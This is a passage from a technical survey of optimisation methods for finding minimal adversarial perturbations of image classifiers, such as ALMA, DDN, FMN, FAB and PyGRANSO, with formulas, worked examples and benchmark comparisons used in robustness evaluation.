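The main drawback is the amount of computation. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 bisection steps of 10,000 iterations each, with 400,000 queries per image and target. An untargeted result on a ten-class problem takes nine such searches, one per wrong class, or 3.6 million queries. Much of this computation was precautionary, since 1,000 iterations usually came close to the final value. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time.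 That removes the bisection, but a single weight is then too small for some images and too large for others.

### LPA: a penalty on perceptual distance

The same idea works for the fixed-budget problem when it is hard to project onto the set of images within the budget. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measured perturbations with LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception. LPIPS is the ℓ2 distance between the two images' activations in a neural network, normalised at each layer. With AlexNet as the network, it had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people in their study noticed the perturbations. But the set of images within a given LPIPS distance is not convex, and there is no formula for projecting onto it.

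Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) maximises

m(x + δ) − λ · max(0, d − ε)

where m is the margin loss, d is the LPIPS distance from the original image and ε is the budget. The misclassification term is now the objective and the distance is the constraint. Despite the name, LPA is a penalty method with a hinge, because λ follows a fixed schedule:

1. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and takes a set number of gradient steps.
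2. If the image is outside the budget at the end, LPA multiplies λ by ten. It then continues from the same point.
3. After five such rounds, in which λ can rise to 100, LPA projects the image into the budget if it is still outside.

LPA chooses the length of each step in LPIPS distance, shrinking it from about ε to ε/10 over a round. It makes a small trial move along the gradient, measures how much the distance changes, and scales the real step to reach the chosen length. The final projection is approximate. One version uses bisection on the straight line back to the original image, and another uses a Newton-type iteration that usually takes two or three steps.

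The projection depends only on distance, not on the classifier's output, so it can turn an adversarial image outside the budget into a non-adversarial one inside it. LPA then reports a failure, even though a better balance between the two terms might have produced an adversarial image within the budget.

Even so, the penalty method worked much better than a projected-gradient method for the same distance. The projected-gradient method must approximate both the best step and the projection at every iteration. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to resist perceptual perturbations on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 29.2% under the projected-gradient method and 2.4% under LPA, the penalty method.

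LPA is too slow for training, where the solver must run on every batch of images. When AlexNet computes the distance and the classifier is a different network, each step takes a total of five passes through the two networks, and LPA repeats its steps for five rounds. Fast-LPA runs only one round, during which λ rises from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. Its results can therefore lie outside the budget, and Liang and colleagues later found that many did. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this acceptable for training but rule out Fast-LPA for evaluation, where an oversized perturbation would count as a success and make the measured robust accuracy too low.

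### PDPGD: adjusting the weight at every step

Bisection on the weight repeats the whole optimisation for each value. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, update the weight and the perturbation together in a single run. They describe the minimum-perturbation problem as a game between two players, one choosing the perturbation and the other the weights. The perturbation player minimises

a‖δ‖ + b · log(1 + e^(−m))

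where a and b are positive weights that add up to 1, and the ratio b/a is the multiplier. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the misclassification constraint. It falls as the margin loss m rises.

The weight player adjusts b using the network's actual prediction, raising it while the prediction is correct and lowering it once the prediction is wrong. Multiplicative updates keep the weights positive, and a moving average smooths the weights.

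The multiplier has to keep changing because the loss is smooth. A hinge loss is zero as soon as the network misclassifies the input, but the logarithmic loss is still 0.69 at the decision boundary and keeps falling beyond it. With a fixed multiplier, the minimum would generally lie to one side of the boundary. Changing the multiplier drives the search back and forth across the boundary, and the solver keeps the smallest successful perturbation it finds.

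The perturbation player uses the smooth loss, while the weight player uses the true yes-or-no constraint. Because the two players optimise different functions, the usual theory of zero-sum games does not apply. Matyasko and Chau cite a result that guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

#### Proximal steps

Gradient descent handles some norms badly. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is usually nonzero only for the pixel value with the largest change. The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a change is zero, and most changes must stay at zero for the perturbation to be sparse. The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their ℓ2 solver repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least.

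PDPGD takes a gradient step on the misclassification loss alone and then reduces the perturbation with a proximal step. If v is the perturbation after the gradient step, the proximal step replaces it with the u that minimises

s‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂²

The number s grows with the step size and the relative weight on the norm. For these norms, a formula or a fast exact procedure gives u. The table shows the result for v = (0.3, 0, −0.4) and s = 0.05.

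| Norm | Effect of the proximal step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | moves every change towards zero by s | (0.25, 0, −0.35) |
| ℓ2 | shortens the whole perturbation by s | (0.27, 0, −0.36) |
| ℓ∞ | lowers the largest changes, by s in total | (0.3, 0, −0.35) |
| ℓ0 | removes changes smaller than √(2s) ≈ 0.316 | (0, 0, −0.4) |

For colour images under ℓ0, PDPGD groups the three colour values of each pixel, so it counts changed pixels and not changed values.

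Each PDPGD run has 500 iterations, and another 500 refine the best result after all restarts. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2, PDPGD with ten restarts took 1,157 seconds, while the Carlini–Wagner solver took 15,230. Robust accuracy under PDPGD, averaged over three models and five budgets, was also lower, at 36.09% against 37.49%. Matyasko and Chau tuned PDPGD's step size for each model but left the Carlini–Wagner solver's at 0.01, which may account for part of the difference in accuracy. The difference in time comes mainly from the 90,000 iterations that the Carlini–Wagner solver's nine bisection steps required.

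### What non-convexity changes

For the convex problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, the multiplier 2 gave an unconstrained problem with the same answer, but such a multiplier is not guaranteed to exist for non-convex problems. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the small example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.6, the solution is x ≈ 0.64, where the cosine is 0.8, and the multiplier is 0.75. A solver that minimises cos x + c sin x with a fixed weight c cannot find this solution for any c. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with slack but has a worse objective value. At the correct multiplier of 0.75, the constrained solution is the maximum of the weighted sum.

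Adjusting the weight λ does not fully fix this. For each λ, the minimum of cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6) is a lower bound on the constrained optimum. The best of these bounds is 0.4, at λ = 1, but the true optimum is 0.8. The difference is called the duality gap.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that are nonzero only when the constraint is violated. In this example, a hinge penalty c · max(0, sin x − 0.6) makes 0.64 the global minimum once c exceeds 2. When c is between 0.75 and 2, 0.64 is only a local minimum, and the objective is lower at π/2. The Carlini–Wagner hinge is a penalty of this kind, so a large enough weight can make the global minimum correct, provided the margin does not flatten out at the boundary. Gradient descent may still stop at a local minimum, and larger weights make its early steps greedier. A large weight does not correct the global minimum in Szegedy and colleagues'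 weighted sum with cross-entropy, because cross-entropy keeps falling after the target class has won.

The quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian helps with non-convex problems. According to *Every Sample Counts* (2026), researchers proposed augmented Lagrangians for inequality constraints to close the duality gap in these problems. *Every Sample Counts* applies one to fine-tuning language models, with a separate constraint for each training example, and finds that it works better than the plain Lagrangian.

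The guarantee is mainly local. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) states the standard result that, under regularity conditions, a large enough quadratic weight makes the augmented Lagrangian strictly convex at a strict local solution of the constrained problem. In the cosine example, with λ at 0.75, any μ above about 1.95 makes 0.64 a local minimum. But at μ = 2 the augmented Lagrangian is still lower at π/2 (0.46) than at 0.64 (0.8), and 0.64 becomes the global minimum only when μ exceeds 6.25. A solver that starts near π/2 could therefore stay there even with the right multiplier.

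An image can have one such local solution on the edge of each nearby misclassified region, and each solution has its own multiplier. A solver that converges to the correct multiplier for one region can therefore miss a smaller perturbation in another.

The quadratic term also helps early in a run, when the multiplier is still a poor estimate. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses it for this reason when searching for a universal perturbation, a single δ that should work on many inputs while each perturbed input satisfies its own constraints.

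### ALMA: an augmented Lagrangian for images

An ordinary augmented Lagrangian method nearly finishes each minimisation before updating the multiplier, as in the four rounds above. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for adversarial perturbations, where a whole run may have only a few hundred iterations. Their solver, ALMA, updates the multiplier after every gradient step.

ALMA minimises the distance D plus a penalty P(y). Here y is the DLR loss from the previous section with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the network is right and negative when it is wrong. With multiplier λ and penalty parameter ρ, the penalty is

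P(y) = λy + λρy² + ρ²y³/6 for y ≥ 0

P(y) = λy/(1 − ρy) for y < 0

The slope of P at the current y becomes the new estimate of the multiplier. At the decision boundary, y = 0, the slope is λ, so the multiplier doesn't change. With λ = ρ = 1, the new estimate is 2.125 at y = 0.5 and 0.44 at y = −0.5. Near the boundary, P curves like a quadratic penalty with μ = 2λρ, so increasing ρ has a similar effect to increasing μ.

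Rony and colleagues rejected a more standard quadratic penalty, although it had done slightly better in an earlier comparison on general problems. They rejected it because its slope grows more slowly while the network still classifies the input correctly. The multiplier then rises too little at each step, so the solver takes longer to find an adversarial example, and ρ increases in the meantime. A higher ρ makes finding one more likely but tends to leave a larger perturbation.

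Updating the multiplier at every step makes it jump. After each jump, the misclassification term dominates and the perturbation grows. ALMA therefore uses a moving average of the estimates. In runs of 1,000 iterations, it keeps 90% of the old multiplier and adds 10% of the new estimate, so an estimate of 2.125 moves a multiplier of 1 only to 1.11. On one handwritten digit, averaging reduced the final ℓ2 size from 2.13 to 1.71.

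Every ten iterations, ALMA multiplies the penalty parameter ρ by 1.2 if it has not yet found an adversarial example and y has not fallen by at least 5%. Conventional methods multiply it by 2 to 100 but update it far less often. *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) reports that, in experiments on other non-convex problems, adjusting the penalty parameter adaptively worked significantly better than raising it on a fixed schedule.

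ALMA also adapts its step size to the distance function D. The same step may be tiny under ℓ1 and huge under LPIPS, so the solver sets the initial step size for each image so that the first step increases D by a chosen amount. Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of the expected final distance, which requires a rough estimate of that distance in advance. The step size stays constant until ALMA finds an adversarial example, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value while the solver reduces the perturbation.

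#### Comparison with earlier solvers

Rony and colleagues compared solvers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three models, one trained normally and two trained to resist perturbations. The table gives the geometric mean of the three models' median ℓ2 perturbation sizes and the average number of queries per image. FMN is the adaptive-budget solver of Pintor and colleagues.

| Solver | Median ℓ2 size | Queries |
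|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 weights × 1,000 iterations | 0.40 | 15,950 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 weights × 10,000 iterations | 0.40 | 156,160 |
| FAB, 1,000 iterations | 0.41 | 12,001 |
| FMN, 1,000 iterations | 0.40 | 2,000 |
| Targeted APGD, with bisection on the budget | 0.38 | 10,666 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 0.40 | 200 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.38 | 2,000 |

ALMA matched the Carlini–Wagner solver's median with about an eightieth of the queries. Running the Carlini–Wagner solver for ten times as many iterations per weight did not improve its median, which suggests that its remaining error came from local minima or from the choice of weight. The longer ALMA run matched targeted APGD with about a fifth of the computation.

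The difference was greater on a digit classifier trained to be provably robust, where the Carlini–Wagner solver succeeded on only 3% of images and ALMA succeeded on all of them. The two solvers differ in their loss, optimiser and method of setting the weight, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

Because ALMA needs only a differentiable distance, Rony and colleagues also ran it with LPIPS. They compared it with a Carlini–Wagner solver adapted to LPIPS and with LPA, which they turned into a minimum-perturbation solver by bisection on the budget. On CIFAR-10, the median distance was 0.0047 for the Carlini–Wagner solver, 0.0060 for ALMA and 0.054 for LPA, but the Carlini–Wagner solver needed more than six times as many queries as ALMA. On ImageNet, ALMA had the smallest median distance, at 0.011, compared with 0.021 for the Carlini–Wagner solver and 0.058 for LPA.

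ALMA's weakest results were under ℓ1. On ImageNet its median perturbation size was 12.10, compared with 8.88 for FAB and 7.58 for FMN, even though FAB found no adversarial example for about 11% of the images and FMN for about 6%. FAB and FMN both use steps designed for the ℓ1 norm. ALMA's ℓ1 perturbations may be larger because it takes ordinary gradient steps, which rarely leave a pixel exactly unchanged.

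## Boundary-following methods and general constrained solvers

A penalty method needs a different weight for each image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the Carlini–Wagner solver on handwritten digits and found that the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

Some solvers search near the decision boundary and control the size of the perturbation directly, without the weight. DDN and FMN adjust a radius after every step, while FAB follows the boundary's tangent plane. General constrained solvers use a weight but set it by the same rule for every problem, so they can also handle distances that the specialised solvers cannot.

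### DDN: separating direction from size

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) works under ℓ2. Each iteration first adjusts a radius ε, according to whether the current perturbation δ fools the network:

ε ← 0.95 ε if it does, 1.05 ε if it does not

It then takes a step of length α along the gradient g of the cross-entropy and rescales the result to length ε:

δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂

δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖₂

Finally, it clips the pixels to the box.

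For the three-pixel linear classifier from the first section, the margin loss is −0.6 at the original image and rises by 1, 2 and 2 per unit increase in the three pixels. The ℓ2 radius is 0.2. If the current perturbation is (0.3, 0, 0), the margin loss is −0.3. The network still classifies the image correctly, so DDN raises ε from 0.3 to 0.315. A step of 0.3 along the gradient gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), and rescaling to norm 0.315 gives (0.257, 0.129, 0.129). The margin loss is now 0.17, so the network misclassifies the image and the next iteration lowers ε to 0.299. The perturbation's norm grew by only 5%, so the margin loss rose mainly because the perturbation now points closer to the gradient.

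Once the direction settles, the radius swings back and forth across the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps tests a slightly smaller radius. The 5% step size is based on the 256 levels of a stored image. Starting from ε = 1, a hundred consecutive decreases reduce the radius to about 0.006, which rounds to a change of one level in one pixel value.

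Cross-entropy does less harm in DDN than in a penalty method, because DDN uses only the direction of the loss gradient and adjusts the radius according to the prediction. The size of the loss therefore doesn't have to be balanced against the distance.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN with 100 iterations took under ten minutes and found perturbations with a median ℓ2 size of 0.32. The Carlini–Wagner solver, with nine weights and up to 10,000 iterations for each, took over 35 hours and found perturbations with a median size of 0.40. DDN failed on 0.4% of the images, but on none when Rony and colleagues ran it for 300 iterations. On handwritten digits, the Carlini–Wagner solver did slightly better, with a median of 1.41 against 1.43 for DDN with 1,000 iterations.

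### FMN: the same idea in four norms

DDN always rescales the perturbation to exactly ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that under other norms, especially those that favour sparse perturbations, this stops the solver from exploring nearby points. Their solver, FMN (fast minimum-norm), allows δ anywhere inside the ball and projects it only if it leaves. It uses the margin loss m and works under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The rule for ε has three cases:

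- If FMN has not yet found an adversarial example, ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ − m/‖∇m‖_q.
- If it has found one but the current point is not adversarial, ε ← (1 + γ) ε.
- If the current point is adversarial, ε ← (1 − γ) ε, or the smallest size found so far if that is lower.

The first case repeats the linear calculation from the first section, where −m is the gap still to close. The divisor ‖∇m‖_q is the sum of the absolute slopes under ℓ∞, the length of the gradient under ℓ2 and the largest slope under ℓ1. FMN then updates the perturbation, where P is the projection onto the ball of radius ε:

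δ ← P(δ + α · ∇m/‖∇m‖₂)

It clips the result to the box. Under ℓ1, this is the ball-then-box shortcut that can leave part of the budget unused.

For the three-pixel classifier under ℓ∞, the slopes add up to 5. FMN starts at the original image and sets ε to 0.6/5 = 0.12, which is the exact radius. A step of length 0.3 gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), and the projection cuts this to (0.1, 0.12, 0.12), where the margin loss is −0.02. This is not yet an adversarial example, so FMN estimates the distance again and sets ε to 0.12 + 0.02/5 = 0.124. The next step and projection change all three pixels by 0.124, and the network misclassifies the image. If γ is 0.05, ε then falls to 0.118, which is below the exact radius, and grows again the next time FMN fails to find an adversarial example. FMN shrinks γ along a cosine curve, so these swings die out. APGD-min, described earlier, adjusts its radius in much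 the same way.

The first estimate is unreliable if the network is nearly flat around the image, because dividing by a tiny gradient gives a huge ε. Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients explain the few cases where FMN did worse than other attacks. On a digit classifier trained to be provably robust, FMN's median ℓ2 perturbation size was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. *HO-FMN* (2024), which searches for better settings for FMN, starts with an infinite ε so that early exploration is unconstrained. FMN can also start from a misclassified image, in which case it uses ten bisection steps to get close to the boundary before the main loop.

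FMN measures its step size α in ℓ2, even when it minimizes a different norm. A step of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial steps of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞.

FMN was less sensitive to its settings than FAB. On one CIFAR-10 model under ℓ1, FMN's median perturbation size was 8.26 with the best settings for each image and 9.52 with one setting for all images. The same change raised FAB's median from 8.79 to 20.48. FMN also converged quickly. On three CIFAR-10 models under ℓ1, it came within 10% of its final result after 31 to 85 forward passes, while FAB needed 72 to 220.

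### FAB: projecting onto the tangent plane

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) builds on DeepFool, an older solver that treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the network misclassifies the point. DeepFool is fast, but nothing in it keeps the point close to the original image. Rony and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 perturbation size of 5.29 with DeepFool and 1.90 with DDN on a digit model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations.

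Croce and Hein added a pull towards the original image x. One iteration of FAB, starting from the current point xᵢ, has four steps:

1. For each wrong class, FAB replaces the boundary with its tangent plane, where the linearised scores of that class and the true class are equal. It keeps the plane nearest to xᵢ.
2. It projects both xᵢ and x onto this plane, staying inside the box. The two moves are dᵢ and d₀.
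3. It mixes the two results and clips them to the box:
   xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + η dᵢ) + α(x + η d₀)
4. If xᵢ₊₁ fools the network, FAB records it and then moves a tenth of the way back towards x.

The share α is ‖dᵢ‖/(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d₀‖), capped at 0.1. It is capped because the tangent plane describes the boundary well only near xᵢ, and x is usually farther away. The factor η is slightly above 1 so that the point crosses the boundary instead of landing just short of it. Croce and Hein used 1.05 on small images.

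Under ℓ2, FAB again starts from the perturbation (0.3, 0, 0). The current point is 0.3/3 = 0.1 from the plane and the original image is 0.6/3 = 0.2 from it, so α would be 1/3, but the cap reduces it to 0.1. The move from the current point leads to (0.335, 0.07, 0.07), and the move from the original image leads to (0.07, 0.14, 0.14). Their mixture is (0.309, 0.077, 0.077), which has length 0.327 and fools the network. FAB records this perturbation, then shrinks it by a tenth to length 0.294, where the network classifies the image correctly again. The next iteration starts from the shrunken perturbation.

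After the last iteration, FAB refines its best point with three forward passes. It uses each pass to estimate where the margin loss crosses zero on the line between the best point and the original image. In the example, this would reduce the perturbation's size from 0.327 to 0.318. If the user asks for restarts, FAB begins each one at a random point half as far from the image as the best adversarial example so far.

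FAB has no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it, because the constant cancels when FAB divides the score gap by its gradient. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits. Robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step. Under FAB, robust accuracy was 0.3% on the original model.

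On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, with 100 restarts each, FAB took 12,093 seconds to cover every budget, while PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets. Across six models trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy under ℓ1 was 29.5% with FAB and 49.5% with PGD. The ℓ∞ averages were closer, at 45.5% and 46.1%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD did better than FAB by 0.9 points under ℓ∞ and 1.5 points under ℓ2.

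FAB needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because step 1 requires a gradient for every class. In the comparison with ALMA, 1,000 iterations of FAB used roughly 12,000 queries on a ten-class problem, since each iteration takes two forward passes and ten gradients. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein therefore proposed a targeted version that follows the boundary with one chosen class, though they still count any misclassification as a success.

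### PyGRANSO: a solver for general constraints

DDN, FMN and FAB all depend on a projection, which has no formula for most distances. Other numerical solvers need no projection, but most require smooth functions, and networks with ReLU activations are not smooth. PyGRANSO requires only that the objective and constraints have gradients almost everywhere. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, ported it from GRANSO, an older MATLAB package, and added automatic gradient computation. The user specifies only the variables, objective and constraints.

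PyGRANSO uses sequential quadratic programming. At each point it replaces the problem with a simpler one, in which the constraints are straight and the objective is a quadratic function. For an objective f and constraints cᵢ ≤ 0, it finds the step d that minimises

μ ∇f · d + Σ sᵢ + ½ d · Hd, subject to cᵢ + ∇cᵢ · d ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0

Each sᵢ is the violation of constraint i that would remain after the step under the straight-line model. The number μ is the weight on the objective, so lowering μ has the same effect as raising the penalty weight in the previous section. The matrix H is an estimate of curvature, which the BFGS method computes from changes in the gradient over earlier steps. In one dimension, if the slope changes from −1 to 0 over a step of 0.5, the estimate is 2.

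In the earlier problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, the slope of x² at x = 0 is zero and the violation is 1. With H = 1, the quadratic problem gives the step d = 1, which reaches the solution, x = 1, directly. PyGRANSO then runs a line search, which checks whether the step lowers the penalised objective μx² + max(0, 1 − x) by enough and shortens the step if not. With μ = 0.25, the penalised objective falls from 1 to 0.25, and the solver accepts the full step.

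With μ = 1, the penalised objective is 1 at both ends of the step, so the line search shortens the step, for example to 0.5. At x = 0.5 the quadratic problem gives d = 0, although the constraint is still violated by 0.5. PyGRANSO detects this lack of progress and, within the same run, lowers the weight μ until the step achieves a sufficient share of the possible reduction in violation.

### Constraint folding and other adjustments

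PyGRANSO was slow and often returned poor results when used directly on images. Liang and colleagues made it practical with several changes and called the result PWCF (PyGRANSO with constraint folding).

The box constraint on a CIFAR-10 image consists of 6,144 inequalities, two for each pixel value, and every one of them enlarges the quadratic problem. Folding combines them into a single constraint:

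‖max(c(x), 0)‖₂ ≤ 0

If three pixels are at 1.1, 0.5 and −0.2, the violations are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and the folded constraint has the value 0.22. It is zero only when every pixel is inside the box. Folding adds a kink, which would cause problems for most solvers but not for PyGRANSO. In an earlier workshop paper, *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) gave three versions of the solver 600 seconds each on an ℓ∞ problem, and only the version with folding finished in time.

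PWCF also reformulates the ℓ∞ norm, because a step along its gradient may adjust only a single pixel value. It limits each pixel value's change to between −ε and ε, and folds these limits. For the minimum-perturbation problem, it minimises an added variable t and requires every change to be at most t in size. Under ℓ1, it gives each pixel value its own tᵢ and minimises their sum. This produced a smaller ℓ1 radius on 17 of 18 CIFAR-10 images.

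The objective and constraints must also have similar scales. An ℓ∞ radius is around 0.01, but the folded constraint combines thousands of violations and can be far larger. PyGRANSO then mainly reduces the constraint violation and hardly reduces the radius. PWCF therefore minimises t√n instead of the radius t, which multiplies the objective by about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Without this factor, the line search failed on one image after about 25 iterations and left a much larger radius.

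In the fixed-budget problem the imbalance is reversed, because the loss can grow without limit and keep the search outside the budget. PWCF therefore caps the margin loss at 0.01 and the cross-entropy at ln K. Once the loss reaches its cap, its gradient is zero and only the constraints guide the search. As a result, PWCF looks for any misclassification within the budget rather than the most confident one.

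To avoid poor local optima, PWCF starts from ten random points and runs briefly from each, typically for 20 iterations on the fixed-budget problem and 50 on the minimum-perturbation problem. It then continues only the most promising run.

### When to stop

APGD, DDN, FMN and FAB stop after a preset number of iterations, and their output does not show whether the search had finished. Scionis and colleagues make the same point about minimum-perturbation solvers in general, which come with no measure of their effectiveness.

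Liang and colleagues tested AutoAttack's default iteration limits on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100. They let APGD and FAB run for 500 iterations on the CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on the ImageNet-100 images, and recorded when each solver found its best point. The solvers often found it after the default limit, which is 100 iterations for APGD. The number of iterations needed varied widely between images, and Liang and colleagues warn that even the longer limits may have been too short.

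The evidence is weaker for APGD than for FAB. APGD scales its step-size schedule to the length of the run, so in a run of 500 iterations the first checkpoint comes at iteration 110. At iteration 100 the solver is still taking its largest steps, and its best point will almost certainly come later. A default run of 100 iterations would have refined its result by then. FAB has no such schedule, so a late best point means that a shorter run would have returned a larger radius, though the experiment does not show how much larger. Scionis and colleagues found that some solvers in their combined evaluation needed only 100 to 200 of the 1,000 available queries, because further iterations rarely improved the result.

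PWCF stops when the total constraint violation and a measure of stationarity are both small enough. The size of the gradient is a poor measure of stationarity near a kink. For example, the slope of |x| is −1 or 1 however close x is to the minimum at zero. PyGRANSO therefore checks whether some weighted combination of the gradients from several recent points, together with those of the constraints, is close to zero. For |x|, weighting the slopes −1 and 1 equally gives exactly zero.

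Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01. When they continued a run on one CIFAR-10 image after it had met both, the result improved only marginally. PWCF also has an iteration limit, usually 400 for the fixed-budget problem and 4,000 for the minimum-perturbation problem on CIFAR-10. A run that reaches the limit has missed at least one tolerance, so the user knows it may need more time.

A run that meets both tolerances still needs checking, because a folded violation of 0.01 could mean that a single pixel value exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 by a third.

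#### What a stationarity test certifies

A solver that passes the test is close to a stationary point, which may not be a global or even a local optimum. Liang and colleagues give the example of maximising max(x, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. The slope at x = 0 is zero, so this point passes the test, but the function's value there is 0, while its maximum is 1, at x = 1.

Gradient masking makes this limitation serious. If rounding makes the loss gradient zero at the original image, that image is a stationary point of the fixed-budget problem and violates no constraint, so the solver can pass both tests without having moved.

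One of PWCF's own experiments shows how far its results can be from a global optimum. Liang and colleagues used it to find the radii of 60 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1.5, a norm between ℓ1 and ℓ2, and then to solve the fixed-budget problem at 0.8 and 1.2 times each radius. With exact radii and a perfect solver, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger one. The measured values were 98.33% and 13%. At the larger budget, PWCF missed perturbations on about one image in eight, although it had found smaller ones for the same images. At the smaller budget, it found a perturbation for one image that was at least 20% smaller than the radius it had returned before. Some of these runs may have reached the iteration limit instead of a stationary point.

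There is also no general proof that PyGRANSO will reach a stationary point. *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions* (2020) reports that in practice BFGS works very well on functions with kinks, but that convergence results cover only a few special cases. *Robust upper estimates for topological entropy via nonlinear constrained optimization* (2025) notes the same gap for the constrained method inside PyGRANSO. A related method by Curtis and Overton does have a convergence proof, but the number of gradients it needs per step grows with the number of variables, so a CIFAR-10 image would require thousands. On the 2025 paper's problems, which don't involve images, an older solver designed for smooth functions converged better and faster than PyGRANSO.

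### Running cost

Liang and colleagues timed PWCF on the same 88 and 85 images, against APGD and FAB with AutoAttack's default settings. PWCF could be about ten times slower than APGD on the fixed-budget problem. On the minimum-perturbation problem, it was faster than FAB on average, except under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Its results under the usual norms were broadly comparable to those of APGD and FAB.

Unlike APGD, PWCF solves quadratic problems at every iteration to choose its step and test for stationarity. FAB is slower than APGD because it needs a gradient for every class. The times are in seconds on one type of GPU, not query counts, so they also depend on how well each program uses the hardware. Liang and colleagues suggest PWCF for evaluations where reliability matters more than speed, and consider it less suitable for adversarial training.

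## Where solvers given the same problem part ways

Two solvers can agree about an image in three ways. They agree on the verdict if both fool the network within a given budget or both fail. They agree on the radius if the smallest perturbations they return have the same size, and on the perturbation if they change the same pixels by the same amounts. Solvers that return the same perturbation also agree on the radius, and solvers that agree on the radius give the same verdict at every budget. But solvers can return different perturbations of the same size, and they can give the same verdict at some budgets while returning different radii. For example, if one solver returns a radius of 0.8 and another returns 1.0, their verdicts match at budgets of 0.5 and 1.2 but differ at 0.9.

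Published comparisons mostly give averages over many images, such as robust accuracy or the mean radius. Two solvers can have nearly equal averages and still disagree on many of the images.

### A two-dimensional example

An input with only two values, x₁ and x₂, is enough to make solvers disagree. Suppose the original input is the origin, there is no pixel box, and the network computes these scores:

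true class: 0

class A: x₁ − 1

class B: 2x₂ − 1.6

Class A overtakes the true class at x₁ = 1, a distance of 1 from the origin. Class B starts further behind, but its score rises twice as fast, so it overtakes the true class at x₂ = 0.8. The ℓ2 robustness radius is therefore 0.8, and the smallest adversarial perturbation is (0, 0.8).

At a budget of 0.9, only class B is within reach, but a solver that maximizes the margin loss by following its gradient misses it. Margin loss depends only on the wrong class with the highest score. At the origin, A scores −1 and B scores −1.6, so the loss depends on A and its gradient is (1, 0). The solver moves along x₁ and stops at (0.9, 0), where the margin loss is −0.1 and B's score is still −1.6. No small move from there within the budget raises the loss.

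Cross-entropy depends on both wrong classes. Its gradient is (p_A, 2p_B), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two classes. At the origin this is (0.234, 0.257), so the first step leans slightly towards B. The path bends further towards B as B's probability grows. It ends near (0.16, 0.89), where class B's score is 0.17, so the solver succeeds.

Cross-entropy fails at a slightly smaller budget. At 0.81, its global maximum within the ball is near (0.18, 0.79), where class B's score is −0.02. A solver that reaches this point has maximized its loss, but the network still classifies the input correctly, although (0, 0.8) lies within the budget. Part of the perturbation raises class A's score, which does not help class B win.

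Minimum-perturbation solvers divide in the same way. A hinge penalty on the untargeted margin, in the style of Carlini and Wagner, also starts towards A. It stops short of A's boundary for any weight below 2 and reaches (1, 0) at a weight of 2, so it returns a radius of 1.0. The same penalty aimed at class B needs a weight of only 0.8 and finds the true radius. Here is where several solvers would settle if they started from the origin:

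| Solver | End point | Found radius |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge penalty aimed at B | (0, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| FAB, which compares the estimated distance to every class | (0, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| DDN, which follows cross-entropy | (0.18, 0.80) | 0.82 |
| FMN, which follows the margin loss | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Hinge penalty on the untargeted margin | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

#### Random starts

Random starting points give the margin-loss solver a chance of finding B. It climbs towards B if B is the leading wrong class at the start, which means 2x₂ − 1.6 > x₁ − 1, or x₂ > 0.3 + x₁/2. This region covers about 31% of the disc of radius 0.9, and the solver ends at (0, 0.9) from any start in it. Five independent starts all miss the region with probability 0.687⁵ ≈ 0.15, so the solver succeeds about 85% of the time. If two people each ran it with five random starts, they would reach different verdicts about a quarter of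 the time.

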